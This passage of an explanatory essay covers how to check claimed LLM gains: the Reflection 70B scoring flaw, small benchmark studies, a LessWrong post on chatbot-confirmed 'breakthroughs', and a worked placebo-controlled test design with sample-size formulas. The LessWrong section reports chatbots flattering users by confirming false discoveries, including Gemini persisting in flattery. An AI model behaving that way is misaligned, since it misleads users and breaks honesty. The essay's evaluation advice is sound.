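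Within days, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that the released model did worse than the original Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU. The developers blamed a faulty upload and gave testers access to a private version. That version did better but still scored below the announced results, and testers couldn't inspect what was running behind it.

Glaive AI published a post-mortem in October, together with the model, its training data and the evaluation code. The evaluation code had used a language model to decide whether two mathematical answers were equal, and had counted an answer as right whenever that model returned an error or anything other than yes or no. The corrected scores were about 95% on GSM8K and 71% on MATH. Meta had reported 95.1% and 68.0% for the original Llama, so almost all of the apparent gain in mathematics disappeared. Some other announced scores, including MMLU, held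 up in the developers' own rerun. The developers also admitted in the post-mortem that they had launched the model without checking it properly.

Developers can catch such problems themselves if their test allows for a bad result. specsmith's *Governance Efficiency Benchmark* (2026) tests a framework that adds rules to a model's work, using seven tasks run twice per condition. It reports that GPT-4o mini passed 9 of 14 runs (64%) without the rules and 8 of 14 (57%) with each of three versions of them. A difference of one run can't show that the rules do harm, but the results don't support the idea that they help overall. Credits ran out partway through testing a second model, and the developers left its results out of the comparison instead of counting the missing runs as failures.

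wshoffner.dev's *I tried to prove agent readiness saves tokens* describes a similar disappointment. The developer had built a tool that scores how easily an AI coding agent can read a software project. After 52 agent runs, the developer still couldn't tell whether a better score saved money, and published the results anyway, including an early number that had looked exciting and didn't hold up. The post also mentions a 2026 study in which machine-generated context files made agents worse on five of eight tasks and raised costs by 20%. Adding text to a prompt can have a real cost, so a fair test has to leave room for a negative result.

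### Checking a breakthrough made with a chatbot

*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, an advice post on the forum LessWrong, addresses people whose chatbot has told them they have made an important discovery. Its warning signs include a long conversation in which the model confirmed the breakthrough and helped put the ideas into mathematical form. It points out that most new scientific ideas, including those of professionals, are wrong.

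The post recommends giving the idea to a leading model that hasn't seen the conversation and deciding beforehand how to react to the answer. This removes some of the flattery that builds up over a long chat, but it still relies on a model's judgement. In a later comment, the author said they planned to drop Gemini from the recommended models because it tended to flatter the user even with the suggested prompt.

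The more important advice is to state a specific, measurable hypothesis, write down what it predicts, and run an experiment that could prove it wrong. Readers objected that plenty of good science, such as observation or explaining known results, doesn't follow these steps. The author largely agreed but worried that people who had been misled would use any exception as an excuse. The objection hardly applies to a prompt file, because a claim that it raises GSM8K accuracy from 45% to 84% is already specific and easy to test.

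### A worked test for a prompt file

A developer who wants to know whether a file raises a model's accuracy from 80% to 85% needs test questions with known answers, and should choose the questions before seeing any results. They should be hard enough that the model gets about 80% right without the file, and preferably new, so that the model can't have memorised them.

Each question goes to the model in three conditions:

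| Condition | Text before the question |
|---|---|
| Baseline | None |
| Placebo | Irrelevant text of the same length |
| File | The file being tested |

The placebo serves the same purpose as the padding in Leviathan and colleagues' experiment. For WFGY, it could be a page of formulas, zones and thresholds for controlling a greenhouse. A fourth condition could give the file's advice in plain English, such as "give two reasons" and "ask if a fact is missing", to test whether the formulas add anything to that advice.

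Every question needs a new session, with memory features switched off, so that no answer can affect another. The model version, temperature and length limit must stay the same throughout. Running the conditions in random order makes it less likely that changes the provider makes during the test will bias the comparison.

Software can grade numerical answers against the key, as long as all conditions use the same answer format. People should grade free text without knowing the condition, so someone must first remove phrases such as "delta_s = 0.32" that would reveal which answers came from the file. Answers that the software can't read should never count as right by default, as they mistakenly did in the Reflection 70B evaluation.

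The number of questions depends on the size of the effect. For a 5% chance of a false alarm when the file does nothing, and an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from p₁ to p₂, each condition needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For a rise from 80% to 85%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.2875 / 0.0025, or about 900 questions per condition. A rise from 80% to 82% would take about 6,000. For the GSM8K gain claimed for WFGY, from 45.3% to 84.0%, it gives only 20. Anyone with access to the right model could test that claim in an afternoon, even with 30 questions per condition to be safe.

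The formula treats the conditions as separate samples. Using the same questions in every condition allows a paired test, which usually needs fewer questions. If the file corrected 7.5% of the answers and made another 2.5% wrong, about 310 questions would be enough. If it corrected 12.5% and made 7.5% wrong, the net gain would be the same, but the test would need about 630 questions because more of the changes would cancel out.

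Suppose the model answers 900 questions per condition and gets 720 right at baseline, 730 with the placebo and 765 with the file. The file beats the baseline by 5 points and the placebo by 3.9. The second difference isolates the effect of the file's content, and its 95% confidence interval is about 0.4 to 7.4 points if we treat the conditions as separate samples. The content probably helps, though perhaps only a little. If the model had got 755 right with the placebo, the difference would be 1.1 points and could easily be due to chance.

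The developer should also record how many tokens each condition uses, since a simple vote might do better at the same cost. If the file still performs better, someone else should then repeat the test with new questions and a second model.
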